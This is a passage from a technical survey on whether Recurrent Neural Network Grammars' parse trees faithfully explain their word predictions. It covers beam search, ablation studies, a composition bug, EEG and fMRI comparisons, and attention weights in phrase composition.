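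This correction does not apply to choosing the best tree. To choose it, Dyer and colleagues drew 100 trees from the parser, slightly flattening its probabilities to get more variety, and took the one with the highest joint probability under the RNNG. The RNNG could rank only the trees that the parser had proposed. The method also gives no left-to-right predictions, because the parser has access to the whole sentence when it proposes a tree.

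### Word-synchronous beam search

Researchers usually use beam search to get a probability for each word from the earlier words alone. The search keeps a limited set of partial parses, called the beam, as it moves through the sentence. The simplest version extends every parse by one action at a time and keeps the most probable results. Stern, Fried and Klein (2017), in *Effective Inference for Generative Neural Parsing*, found that this fails badly for a relative of the RNNG. Their model had 26 actions for opening a phrase and 6,870 for generating a word, so opening another phrase nearly always had a higher probability than generating the particular word that came next. The beam filled up with parses that opened phrase after phrase. Even with room for 1,000 parses, the search reached an F1 of only 52.97.

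Word-synchronous beam search avoids most of this problem by comparing parses that have reached the same word. To get from one word to the next, the program does the following:

1. It starts with the partial parses that have just generated the current word.
2. It extends each of them by every permitted action. The only word it allows is the one that actually comes next in the text.
3. It keeps the k most probable results.
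4. It sets aside those that have generated the next word and returns to step 2 with the others.
5. Once enough parses have reached the next word, it keeps the best of them, often k/10, and starts again from there.

In step 3, actions that open phrases still compete with the action that generates the next word. Stern and colleagues therefore let a few parses that generate the word (k/100 in their experiments) skip that step.

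The sum of the probabilities in the beam approximates the probability of the words so far. Dividing it by the sum at the previous word gives the probability of the latest word, and Hale and colleagues computed surprisal from this ratio. Chelba and Jelinek's *Structured Language Modeling for Speech Recognition* used an older variant, which averaged the word predictions of the parses it kept, after rescaling their weights to add up to 1. A beam can only leave parses out, so its sum cannot exceed the true probability of the text. Brian Roark's thesis, *Robust Probabilistic Predictive Syntactic Processing*, therefore treats the perplexity from such a sum as an upper bound.

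The beam contains the partial parses the model is weighing at each word, along with their weights, and it requires no second network. This makes it a better source of explanations than a sample of finished trees, as long as it has not dropped the parse that matters. If the beam had room for only one parse, the program in the example would keep the wrong reading and give "was" a probability of 0.0001. For sentences of this kind, Timkey and colleagues found that even in a beam of 1,000 parses, all of them often shared the reading that later turned out to be wrong.

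### Whose tree the reader sees

In *Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking Effects*, Fried, Stern and Klein (2017) searched the RNNG directly, which let them test how much its published trees depended on the discriminative parser. They took candidate trees from different sources and each time chose the one with the highest probability under the RNNG. The F1 scores are for the development section of the Penn Treebank.

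| Source of candidate trees | F1 of the RNNG's choice |
|---|---|
| Discriminative parser | 93.45 |
| Discriminative parser and RNNG | 92.78 |
| RNNG | 89.55 |

Adding the RNNG's own candidates made its choices less accurate. In some sentences, the RNNG gave a higher probability to a tree that the parser had not proposed and that matched the linguists' tree less closely. Fried and colleagues concluded that the usual procedure combines two models, and that the parser's short list hides some of the RNNG's errors. Incomplete search partly explains the low score in the last row, since accuracy was still rising at the largest beam they tried, but it cannot explain the drop from 93.45 to 92.78, because adding candidates can only raise the probability of the RNNG's choice.

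An explanation is worse when it hides the model's parsing errors. If the RNNG gives most of its weight to an incorrect tree, replacing that tree with a more accurate one makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate parser alongside each RNNG and evaluated that parser's highest-scoring tree, so the RNNG had no part in choosing the tree. Their F1 scores therefore describe trees from a network that has access to the whole sentence and generates no words. They note that one could instead sample trees from the parser and rank them with the RNNG, as Dyer and colleagues had done.

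### How concentrated the weights are

These distinctions would matter less if one tree had nearly all the weight. Kim and colleagues report the entropy of the distribution over trees, which is the average surprisal of a tree drawn from it. For the RNNG trained on annotated trees from the Penn Treebank, the separate parser's entropy was 1.56 per sentence, compared with 26.07 for a uniform choice among all binary trees.

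Converting these figures into numbers of trees requires knowing whether they are in bits or nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Dyer and colleagues count 56,684 words and punctuation marks in the 2,416 test sentences, an average of about 23.5 per sentence. By the formula above, a sentence of 23 words has about 91 billion trees and one of 24 words has 343 billion. The uniform figure, 26.07, falls between the natural logarithms of these numbers, 25.2 and 26.6, and far below their base-2 logarithms, 36.4 and 38.3, so the unit is the nat.

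An entropy of H nats is equivalent to a choice among e^H equally likely trees, just as perplexity gives the equivalent number of equally likely words. The parser's 1.56 nats correspond to about 4.8 trees, and the uniform choice to about 2 × 10^11. Knowing the whole sentence therefore rules out almost every tree but usually leaves more than one. In the Chinese data, the parser's entropy was 6.23 nats, or about 500 trees.

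An effective number of 4.8 could come from five trees with nearly equal weights, or from one tree with 70 per cent of the weight and 24 others with 1.25 per cent each. The figure also describes the separate parser after it has processed the complete sentence, whereas explaining a word requires the RNNG's weights before that word. Kim and colleagues report another entropy for the RNNG's own decisions about structure, each of which it makes without access to later words. This entropy is 7.65 nats per sentence, equivalent to about 2,100 trees. It adds up uncertainty over the whole sentence, so it does not give the number of parses the model is weighing at any one word, but it suggests that the weights are less concentrated during prediction than afterwards.

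### When one tree is enough

For text that an RNNG generated, the tree it built is the only one to report. For other text, a single partial parse is a fair summary if it supplies nearly all of the word's probability. A high weight before the word is not enough. In the example, the two parses have an entropy of only 0.2 nats, equivalent to 1.2 equally likely trees, but the higher-weighted one is still the wrong explanation for "was".

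Maina-Kilaas and Levy prove how much surprisal rises on average when a program keeps only one parse, drawn at random according to the weights. In the example, the surprisal of "was" is then 13.3 bits in 95 per cent of draws and 2.3 bits in the rest, an average of 12.7 bits instead of the 6.6 bits obtained with all the parses. The excess, here 6.1 bits, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights before and after the word, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A single tree therefore gives the correct surprisal if the word leaves the weights unchanged, or if only one parse had any weight to begin with.

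Where the excess is large, an explanation needs several parses, each with its weight and the probability it gives the word. Long sentences probably need several parses more often. *Monte Carlo Syntax Marginals for Exploring and Using Dependency Parses* (2018) drew 100 parses per sentence from a parser that links words in pairs, and found that entropy generally rose with sentence length.

A list of parses can also be misleading, because many of them may differ only in details. Two parses of "The girl fed the lamb" may agree on who did the feeding and differ only in whether a phrase such as "with a bottle" will follow. Timkey and colleagues grouped the parses in the beam by interpretation and added up the weights in each group. In this example, that would give two entries for "was", one in which the lamb was fed and one in which the girl was fed.

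## Paths around the parse, and experiments that remove them

Even when one parse has nearly all the weight, earlier words may affect the prediction through paths that the parse does not show. Researchers have studied this mainly by removing parts of the model and measuring how much worse it performs.

### Three records of the same sentence

The original RNNG keeps the same information in more than one form. In their 2016 study of what RNNGs learn about syntax, Kuncoro and colleagues point out that the buffer and the action history together determine the structure of the stack. Given the words "The hungry cat" and the seven actions up to NT(VP), a reader could replay the actions and rebuild the partial parse "(S (NP The hungry cat) (VP". The stack also receives every word and every opened phrase, but it is the only one of the three that uses composition, whereas "hungry" remains a separate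 item in the buffer until the end of the sentence.

The formula for the state vector shows what this redundancy allows. The matrix W multiplies three vectors joined end to end, so it consists of three blocks, one for each vector:

u_t = tanh(W_o o_t + W_s s_t + W_h h_t + c)

The buffer term, W_o o_t, depends only on the words, so it stays the same if an experimenter substitutes another parse. The history term, W_h h_t, changes with the parse, but it treats brackets as symbols in a flat sequence. Only the stack term, W_s s_t, contains phrase vectors. Training determines how large each term's weights are, and it rewards accurate prediction whichever term produces it.

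In an extreme case, some coordinates of u_t could depend only on the buffer. The model could use only those to choose a word once it had decided to generate one, and use the others to open and close phrases. Such an RNNG would work like the imaginary model that combines a plain LSTM with an independent parser.

The buffer and the history are therefore different kinds of side channel. A model that relies on the buffer does not use the parse. A model that relies on the history may respond strongly to the parse, since the history contains the brackets. But it violates routing, because it never has to compress a finished phrase into one vector.

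### Retraining without the stack, the buffer or the history

Kuncoro and colleagues expected the stack to be essential and the other two structures dispensable. They trained four reduced versions of the RNNG from scratch on the Penn Treebank, with the same settings as the original. Three lacked one structure each, and the fourth had only the stack. The table gives their results on the test sentences, along with those of an LSTM trained on the words alone.

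| Model | Perplexity | Parsing F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full RNNG | 105.2 | 93.3 |
| Without the history | 105.7 | 93.2 |
| Without the buffer | 106.1 | 93.3 |
| Without the stack | 113.1 | 92.5 |
| Stack only | 101.2 | 93.6 |
| LSTM without trees | 113.4 | – |

Removing the stack from the RNNG worsened its predictions by about a tenth of a bit per word, which was nearly all of its advantage over the LSTM. The version without a stack still parsed well, with an F1 less than one point below the full model's, and it still had the brackets in its history when it predicted each word. Yet it predicted words no better than a model that had never been trained on trees. Its parses may have helped with some words and hurt with others, but on average they were almost useless for prediction.

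Kuncoro and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from composition. They argue that every reduced version has enough information to reconstruct the partial parse, so the versions differ mainly in whether they turn a finished phrase into a single vector. An earlier model by Do Kook Choe and Eugene Charniak supports this reading. It used an LSTM to generate trees as strings of words and brackets, without composition, and its F1 was 92.6, almost the same as the RNNG's without a stack.

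Removing the stack, however, removes more than composition. When an RNNG closes a phrase, it also returns the phrase's summary to an earlier stack state, which keeps the open labels and the most recent phrases near the top. This could help even if the phrase vectors were poor. A version that still removed finished phrases from the stack but replaced them with uninformative vectors would separate the two effects, but Kuncoro and colleagues did not train one.

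The stack-only model's good result also needs explaining, because the full model could have matched it by learning to ignore the buffer and the history. Kuncoro and colleagues conjecture that the full model overfits by learning patterns in those two sequences that hold in the training text but not in new text. This would also explain why removing only one of them didn't help, since the model could still overfit to the other. However, they report a single figure for each version, and differences of half a point could be due to chance.

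If the conjecture is right, the full model relies on its side channels, and its tree shows only part of what determines its predictions. In the stack-only version, given a parse, the words of a finished phrase can affect later predictions only through the phrase vector, so routing holds by construction. This version also predicted best of the models in the table, so removing the side channels did not reduce accuracy on this corpus. Later researchers, including Hale and colleagues and Noji and Oseki, often used it.

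### Removing a part before or after training

Because each version was trained separately, the comparison measures what an architecture can do but doesn't directly measure what the original trained network relied on. Suppose a network has two identical inputs, A and B, and learns to use only B. A new network trained without B will learn to use A and do just as well. The ablation then shows no loss, even though the original network depended entirely on B.

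This objection is weaker when the retrained model does perform worse. If the full RNNG ignored its stack, it would be equivalent to a network without one. Kuncoro and colleagues trained a network without a stack, and its perplexity was 113.1, compared with 105.2 for the full model, so the full model almost certainly uses its stack. But the small losses from removing the buffer or the history are very weak evidence of how much the full model uses them, because another structure can supply most of the same information.

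The alternative is to disable a part of a network that has already been trained. In an RNNG, a researcher could replace the buffer's vector with one from an unrelated sentence, keep everything else fixed, and measure how much the next-word probabilities change. This tests how much the trained network itself relies on the buffer. It can exaggerate that reliance, because the network receives combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, and some of the change may come from the mismatch.

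A random control helps with that problem. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) searched trained models for neurons used to judge sentences from hierarchical grammars, and for others used with grammars based on linear order. It disabled the top 1 per cent of each set and compared the effect with that of disabling random neurons. Disabling the linear set reduced accuracy on linear grammars more than disabling the hierarchical set did. This held consistently in English and Italian but only sometimes in Japanese. Kuncoro and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the RNNG.

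### An accidental ablation

A programming error provided another ablation. Dyer and colleagues explain in a corrigendum that the code behind the first published RNNG results replaced the last part of every phrase with a second copy of the phrase's label. For the noun phrase in "The hungry cat meows", the composition function received "NP The hungry NP", so the phrase vector contained nothing about the cat.

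Losing the last part matters a lot in English, because the last word of a simple noun phrase is usually its main noun. The effect was worse for phrases with only one part. For "(VP meows)", the function received the label twice and no word. In a subject such as "Parts of the river valley", a treebank normally puts "Parts" in its own noun phrase inside a larger one. The faulty code removed "Parts" when it closed the inner phrase and "of the river valley" when it closed the outer one, so no words contributed to the vector for the whole subject.

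The error did not affect the buffer, the history, or words in phrases that were still open, since those words are separate items on the stack. Once the phrase "The hungry cat" was closed, the model could therefore still use "cat" to predict the verb, but only through the buffer or the history.

Dyer and colleagues corrected the code and repeated the experiments:

| Result | With the error | Corrected | LSTM |
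|---|---|---|---|
| English perplexity | 102.4 | 105.2 | 113.4 |
| Chinese perplexity | 171.9 | 148.5 | 207.3 |
| English parsing F1 | 92.4 | 93.3 | – |
| Chinese parsing F1 | 82.7 | 86.9 | – |

In English, the faulty model predicted words slightly better, by about 0.04 bits per word. It also clearly outperformed the LSTM, even though its phrase vectors lacked some of the most important words. Either the model did not need those words after their phrases had closed, which is hard to believe for subjects and verbs, or it obtained them from the buffer and the history. The second explanation agrees with the conjecture that the full RNNG relies on those two sequences.

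The English result also complicates the claim that the stack is useful because of composition. With damaged phrase vectors, the perplexity was 102.4, much closer to the 101.2 of the stack-only model than to the 113.1 of the model without a stack. Some of the stack's benefit may therefore come from how it organises the sentence rather than from what the phrase vectors contain. However, each damaged vector still held the phrase's label and all of its parts except the last, which may have been enough when combined with the buffer.

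In Chinese, by contrast, correcting the error reduced perplexity by about a fifth of a bit per word, so the side channels did not make up for the missing parts. The corrigendum does not explain why the languages differ. The Chinese test set had only 348 sentences, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to sample size alone.

The correction improved parsing in both languages, and Dyer and colleagues take this as evidence that correct composition is crucial. But in English it also made the word predictions slightly worse. If the predictions had depended closely on the parse trees, one would expect the two to improve together.

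The comparison cannot show how much information went through the side channels, partly because the correction also fixed the same error in the discriminative parser that proposes trees to the RNNG. That parser's F1 rose from 89.8 to 91.7 in English and from 80.7 to 84.6 in Chinese. Better proposals probably account for some of the RNNG's improvement in parsing. They can also lower the estimated perplexity, which is usually too high when the parser misses probable trees. This may explain part of the improvement in Chinese perplexity, but it is unlikely to explain the English result, because English perplexity was lower with the worse parser.

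The faulty model was also trained with the error in place, so it may have learned to depend on the buffer and the history more than a correct model would. Introducing the same error into a correctly trained RNNG would better test what that network relies on.

### Brackets without a stack

Average perplexity may hide differences on the sentences where structure matters most. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared a full RNNG, a plain LSTM and an ActionLSTM on such sentences. The ActionLSTM is an RNNG without its stack and buffer. It predicts words and parsing actions from the sequence of earlier actions, so it has the brackets but no composition, and it parsed with an F1 of 92.81. All three models learned from the same Penn Treebank sentences, but only the RNNG and the ActionLSTM received the trees.

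One set of tests used "ever", which normally needs a negative word in the right position. "No senator that supported the measure has ever found any support" is grammatical, but "The senator that supported no measure has ever found any support" is not, because its "no" is inside the relative clause. The ActionLSTM gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence in 88 per cent of cases and the RNNG in 85 per cent. The difference was not significant, and both did better than the LSTM. For this construction, training on trees helped, and composition gave no further improvement. None of the models had fully learned the rule, since a negative word in the wrong place also made "ever" less surprising. With "any" in place of "ever", none of them did better than chance.

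Composition made more difference in sentences where a word such as "what" stands for something missing later on. "I know that the lion devoured the gazelle at sunrise" is grammatical, and so is "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", which has a gap after the verb. Swapping "that" and "what" makes both ungrammatical. Wilcox and colleagues measured how much the swap raised each sentence's surprisal and added the two increases. If the swap adds 3 bits in one sentence and 4 in the other, the score is 7 bits. A score of 0 means that the model has not connected "what" with the gap.

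They then lengthened the subject, as in "I know what your friend in the hat gave to Alex last weekend". The longest additions had 8 to 12 words. The table gives the effect size, which is the average score divided by its standard deviation across the test sentences.

| Addition to the subject | RNNG | ActionLSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 1.3 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Short | above 1.3 | below 0.4 | 0.98 |
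| Medium | above 1.3 | below 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Long | above 1.3 | below 0.4 | 0.37 |

The RNNG's stack may explain its results. Just before "gave", three items are above "what" on the stack: the open label of the clause, the vector for the subject and the open label of the verb phrase. A longer subject adds no items because it is still one vector. The ActionLSTM's sequence contains brackets as well as words, and each extra one puts "what" further back. This may be why the ActionLSTM did worse than the plain LSTM after a short addition.

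The same explanation predicts that composition will not help when the phrases between "what" or "who" and the gap are still open. In "I know who the chauffeur said your aunt insulted at the party", the clause that begins with "the chauffeur said" is still open at the gap. Each further clause of this kind adds open labels to the stack. With even one such clause, neither the RNNG nor the ActionLSTM showed a significant effect, though the RNNG did slightly better with one clause in a different test. The training text may also have contained too few examples. It had 13,907 sentences with a gap of this general type, but the connection crossed two levels of clauses in only 758 of them and three levels in only 19.

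Across the 13 grammatical conditions in which Wilcox and colleagues expected a strong effect, the RNNG outperformed the LSTM in eight and the ActionLSTM in six. Results for subject-verb agreement were similar. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found that giving a model syntactic information did not by itself improve agreement, but building the network according to the syntax did.

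The results for longer subjects are better evidence for the stack than the perplexity scores are, because the RNNG's success followed the shape of the tree, and adding words within a finished phrase made no difference. The evidence is still indirect, because the RNNG in these tests had all three data structures, and Wilcox and colleagues did not change its parse while keeping the words the same. The RNNG also had a buffer, which the ActionLSTM lacked, although the buffer's plain sequence of words is unlikely to explain why the subject's length did not matter.

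### Brain recordings with and without composition

Hale and colleagues looked for the effect of composition in brain activity. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records small changes in voltage on the scalp, while 33 people listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. If people compose phrases as they listen, a model that does so might predict their brain activity better. Hale and colleagues compared an RNNG with their version without composition. They also trained an LSTM on the words alone. All three models learned from the book's other eleven chapters, only 24,941 words in total.

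The two main measures the models provided for each word were surprisal, calculated from the parses in a beam, and distance, the number of parsing steps the beam search needed to reach the word. Distance measures the work of searching for a parse and is not directly connected to the word's probability.

For each measure, Hale and colleagues first predicted the EEG signal from features such as word frequency, loudness and the LSTM's surprisal. They then added the measure from the model without composition, and finally the same measure from the full RNNG. After each addition, they tested whether the prediction improved. Because they ran 24 tests, they set the significance threshold at p = 0.002 instead of the usual 0.05.

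Surprisal from the full RNNG improved the prediction of the early response, at the front of the head 200 to 400 milliseconds after a word began, at all three beam sizes listed (p-values from 0.0003 to 0.0014). Surprisal from the model without composition did not meet the significance threshold. For the late response, further back on the head at 600 to 700 milliseconds, distance from the model without composition was already a significant predictor. Adding distance from the full RNNG improved the prediction slightly, but the p-values, between 0.04 and 0.07, were well short of the threshold.

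The early response is the relevant one for word prediction because it involves surprisal. It indicates that composition made the RNNG's word probabilities more like human listeners' expectations. This is evidence about what composition contributes to an architecture, but it does not test faithfulness, because a model could match human brain activity even if its displayed parse did not produce its predictions. The two versions were also trained separately, and Hale and colleagues used the first chapter, the one people heard, to decide when to stop training the RNNG.

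Brain imaging studies have continued this work with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. *Localizing Syntactic Composition with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Sugimoto, Yoshida and colleagues, 2024) cites *Localizing syntactic predictions using recurrent neural network grammars* (Brennan, Dyer and colleagues, 2020) for the finding that RNNGs predict fMRI signals better than LSTMs do. Sugimoto and colleagues analysed recordings from 34 people reading Japanese newspaper articles. A left-corner RNNG, which opens a phrase only after completing its first part, predicted the signals in some language areas of the brain better than both an LSTM and a top-down RNNG.

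Sugimoto and colleagues did not test an RNNG without composition, so the study cannot separate composition from the other differences between an RNNG and an LSTM. The models' surprisals also differed little after conversion into expected fMRI signals. Those from the LSTM and both RNNGs had correlations of about 0.99 with one another, and those from a model based on counts of five-word sequences had a correlation of 0.98 with them. Any advantage for the RNNG has to come from the small part of the signal that the models do not share.

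### More training text

The early ablations used about a million words, and a model trained on more text might rely on its parse to a different degree. Noji and Oseki trained an RNNG on 42 million tokens, in addition to the one they trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Both had only the stack, and an automatic parser produced their training trees. The tests used controlled pairs of sentences, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and the same sentence with "know". The syntactic generalization score rose consistently with the amount of training text. On two groups of tests, one of them on agreement, the larger RNNG was the only one of their models to outperform GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019. It also outperformed an LSTM of the same size, trained on the same text, in every group except one.

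The exception was mainly due to sentences like "What he did was prepare the meal". Replacing "did" with "ate" makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a good model should assign a lower probability to "prepare the meal". The LSTM was almost perfect on these pairs, and the RNNGs did badly. The trees in the training data have the same brackets and labels for "What he did" and "What he ate", so the visible structure doesn't distinguish the two sentences. The LSTM can learn that "did" often comes before a verb such as "prepare".

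From this, Noji and Oseki conjecture that as training data or model size grows, RNNGs rely more on the structure they are given and lose some shortcuts based on individual words. Their experiments do not establish this, since the RNNG trained on 42 million tokens already failed in much the same way as the larger one. An earlier RNNG, which other researchers had trained on a similar amount of news text, behaved more like the LSTM. Noji and Oseki suggest this may be because it had smaller hidden layers or was trained less effectively. The LSTM succeeded, but its accuracy fell sharply when extra words came between the two parts of the construction.

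More text also could not have strengthened routing in these models, since a stack-only RNNG has it by design. More text might change the content of the phrase vectors. By the time the model reaches "prepare", the word "did" has gone through several rounds of composition. The final vector could still distinguish "did" from "ate", but apparently either it does not or the model does not use the difference. A higher score could also come from better phrase vectors, better parsing or greater reliance on the parse, and no ablation in the study separates these.

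If the original RNNG did worse than its stack-only version because of overfitting, side channels should do less harm with more text. Later results for Transformers fit this prediction. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) trained eight pairs of models that generate trees and compose phrases, using a news corpus of about 42 million tokens. In each pair, one model could still use the separate parts of a finished phrase, while an attention mask limited the other to the phrase vector.

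Access to the separate parts lowered perplexity in all eight pairs. In the pair with the best result, perplexity was 18.11 with access and 22.30 without it, a difference of 0.3 bits per word. Both perplexities are upper bounds, estimated from 300 sampled trees per sentence. A model that ignored the extra information would be equivalent to one without it, so a gain this large is good evidence that the models with access use it. Zhao and colleagues also found that access helped with writing summaries and continuing dialogues.

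Grammar tests gave a more mixed result. When every phrase had exactly two parts, removing access improved the syntactic generalization score in all four pairs, by between 0.7 and 2.3 points out of 100. When phrases could have any number of parts, it lowered the score in two pairs, from 79.6 to 73.4 and from 78.1 to 75.6. In the other two pairs, composition worked so badly that all four models scored below 52. Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing access helps grammar only if the phrase vectors are good enough to replace the parts. Closing the side channels gave Kuncoro and colleagues a better language model on the Penn Treebank, but it made word prediction worse in Zhao and colleagues' larger models.

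## What the vector for a phrase contains

In a stack-only RNNG, routing holds by design, but sufficiency may still fail. Nobody can read a phrase vector directly, and it may contain information that the brackets and labels do not show, or lack information that they would lead a reader to expect.

### What the label NP leaves out

Grammatical number, which distinguishes "The hungry cat" from "The hungry cats", is a simple case. *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models* (An, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared the surprisal of singular and plural verbs after different subjects. An RNNG trained on the Penn Treebank favoured "is" after "The window" and "are" after "The windows".

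The RNNG's verb preferences do not always follow English grammar. In English, two nouns joined by "and" take a plural verb, whatever the number of each noun. The RNNG favoured a plural verb after "The door and the windows", but it had no significant preference for one after "The doors and the window" or "The door and the window". Someone who read the tree correctly and applied English grammar would predict the wrong preference for the last two phrases. An and colleagues found that the models they tested behaved roughly as if they added up the two nouns' numbers, giving the later noun more weight. The RNNG used the original settings, so it presumably had a buffer too, and the result does not isolate the effect of the phrase vector.

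Readable labels can also hide extra information in image classifiers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score pictures of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The pictures contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always no. A second network, given only these two scores, still told odd digits from even ones 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. In one experiment by Almudévar and colleagues, an ordinary concept bottleneck model identified the shape of an object correctly every time, although shape was not one of its concepts. The strongest version of their penalty on extra information reduced that accuracy to about 30 per cent.

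*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of this leakage is necessary when the readable concepts leave out something the task requires. Phrase labels leave out such information, including grammatical number, so it would make little sense to strip phrase vectors down to their labels. The alternative is to find out what else the vectors contain.

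### A composition step with visible weights

Kuncoro and colleagues tried to do this in 2016 by changing how a stack-only RNNG composes phrases. They replaced the bidirectional LSTM with gated attention, which gives each part of a phrase a weight that a researcher can read. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Let c_1, c_2, … be the vectors for the parts of the phrase, which may be words or smaller phrases. Let u be the summary of the parser's state, from which the model also predicts its next action. The phrase's label has two learned vectors, o and t. The first equation computes the weights:

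a = softmax([c_1 c_2 …]ᵀ V [u; o])

The learned matrix V combines with the parser state and the label to produce a score for each part. Softmax turns these scores into weights in the same way as an RNNG turns the scores of actions into probabilities. The model then forms a weighted sum of the parts, m = a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + …, and uses it to compute a gate:

g = σ(W_1 t + W_2 m + b)

W_1, W_2 and b are learned parameters, and σ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate is a vector with one value for each coordinate of the phrase vector. It determines how much of that coordinate comes from the label and how much from the parts:

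c = g ⊙ t + (1 − g) ⊙ m

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The result, c, is the phrase vector, which the model can use as one of the parts when it closes a larger phrase.

For example, in a verb phrase made up of "handle" and a noun phrase, the trained model gave the verb a weight of 0.09 and the noun phrase 0.91. If the gate is 0.2 in some coordinate, the label supplies 0.2 of the mixture in that coordinate, the noun phrase supplies 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.728, and the verb supplies 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072.

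The change did not make the model worse. Its perplexity was 100.9, compared with 101.2 for the stack-only RNNG with the original composition step, and its parsing F1 was 93.5, compared with 93.6.

### Which parts have the most weight

Linguists often describe a phrase as having a head, a main word that determines its grammatical behaviour. If the RNNG had learned something similar, most of the weight in each phrase should fall on one part. Kuncoro and colleagues measured this with the perplexity of the weights, which is the number of equally weighted parts that would be equally spread out. Weights of 0.91 and 0.09, for example, have a perplexity of about 1.35. The average was well below 2 for every type of phrase, so the weights usually favoured one part, though the other parts usually received some weight too.

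The table gives some of their examples. NP, VP and PP (prepositional phrase) stand for parts that the model had already composed.

| Type | Parts and weights |
|---|---|
| Noun phrase | the 0.00, final 0.18, hour 0.81 |
| Noun phrase | both 0.02, stocks 0.03, and 0.06, futures 0.88 |
| Noun phrase | NP 0.01, and 0.98, NP 0.01 (a fourth part had 0.00) |
| Verb phrase | handle 0.09, NP 0.91 |
| Verb phrase | did 0.39, n't 0.60, VP 0.01 |
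| Prepositional phrase | at 0.99, NP 0.01 |
| Prepositional phrase | from 0.39, NP 0.49, PP 0.12 |

In simple noun phrases, the last noun had the most weight, adjectives had some, and words such as "the" had almost none. In prepositional phrases, the preposition nearly always dominated. Both patterns agree with at least some linguistic accounts of which word is the head of a phrase. Surprisingly, the object often outweighed the verb in verb phrases, even though every standard set of rules treats the verb as the head. In phrases joined by "and", either the first or the last part could dominate when the parts were single nouns, but "and" itself had the most weight when they were whole noun phrases.

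Kuncoro and colleagues measured the overall agreement by treating the part with the largest weight as the head of each phrase. They attached the other parts to the head and repeated this at every level of the tree to link each word to the word it depends on. They then compared these links with those from two sets of handwritten head rules. The links agreed for 49.8 per cent of words under Michael Collins's rules and 40.4 per cent under the Stanford rules. Kuncoro and colleagues attribute the difference to the Stanford rules' greater use of meaning.

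These percentages may overstate how widespread the disagreement is, because one unusual choice of head changes several links. Suppose the weights make the object the head of the verb phrase in "The cat chased the mouse" but agree with Collins's rules everywhere else. "Chased" then depends on "mouse" instead of the reverse, and "cat" also depends on "mouse", which becomes the head of the sentence. Only the two links for "the" still match, out of five, so agreement is 40 per cent. The actual errors fit this explanation. Under Collins's rules, about 90 per cent of the links from verbs were wrong, against about 50 per cent for nouns, 30 per cent for words such as "the" and 6 per cent for particles such as "up".

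Agreement with head rules also measures plausibility. If the phrase vector for "handle" and its object does consist mostly of the object, the weights describe the model correctly where the linguists' rules do not.

### Phrase vectors learned without labels

Kuncoro and colleagues also trained a gated-attention RNNG on trees with brackets but no labels. Its unlabelled F1, which counts only whether the brackets are in the right places, was 93.5, compared with 94.2 for the model trained with labels. The small difference suggests that phrase vectors don't depend heavily on labels such as NP and VP. Kuncoro and colleagues did not report the unlabelled model's perplexity, so the comparison covers parsing but not word prediction.

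The phrase vectors still reflected phrase categories, although the model had never received those labels. Kuncoro and colleagues plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar ones close together. Noun phrases, verb phrases and clauses largely formed separate clusters, so the model had learned these categories from the words and unlabeled brackets alone.

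Some clusters mix the annotators' categories. The Penn Treebank distinguishes prepositional phrases from SBARs, which are clauses with an introductory word such as "that" or "because". In a sample of 40 phrases of these two types, the vectors depended more on the introductory word than on the category. Phrases beginning with words such as "for", "at" or "by" were close together whether they were prepositional phrases or clauses. Phrases with "because" and "of" formed clusters of their own. But clauses with and without "that" had similar vectors.

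This model's trees contain only brackets and words, but its phrase vectors contain categories, and they group phrases in ways that the standard labels do not. This is direct evidence that a phrase vector can contain something different from what its label suggests. But a plot can show only that vectors are similar, not that the model uses the similarity when it predicts the next word. Kuncoro and colleagues also note that training with labels would probably change the clusters.

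### How far the weights explain the vector

The attention weights can give a misleading picture of what the phrase vector contains. One reason is that the gate can make them almost irrelevant. If the gate is 0.99 in every coordinate, the vector for "handle" and its object consists almost entirely of the label, and the object's attention weight of 0.91 becomes a weight of less than 0.01 in the mixture. Kuncoro and colleagues analysed the attention weights but not the gate. The lengths of the vectors also matter, since a part with a small weight and a long vector can contribute more than one with a large weight and a short vector.

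The weights also do not correspond to single words once phrases are nested. A weight of 0.91 on a noun phrase does not show which of its words contributed to the phrase's vector. Multiplying the weights down the tree would give a rough answer, but only if the gates at each level pass on the vectors of the parts.

The vector for a phrase can also depend on context outside the phrase. The formula for the weights includes u, which summarises the whole stack when the phrase closes, including everything before the phrase. Replacing the subject of a sentence could therefore change the weights inside its verb phrase, and so change the verb phrase's vector. Routing, as defined earlier, requires each vector on the stack to be computed only from what that item contains, so the gated-attention RNNG does not strictly satisfy it. The effect is limited, because context can only change the proportions in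 which the parts are mixed. With two parts, those proportions are set by a single number. With one part, context has no effect because the weight is always 1.

In the unsupervised RNNG of Kim and colleagues, words outside a phrase do not affect the phrase's vector. Each item on the model's stack has two vectors, one for the item itself and one for the state of the stack LSTM at that point, which includes everything below. When the model composes two items, it uses only the items' own vectors. The original bidirectional LSTM also excludes outside context, but neither design supplies weights that a person can read. Some Transformer models, discussed in the next section, let outside context into composition through a different mechanism.

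### The dispute over attention as explanation

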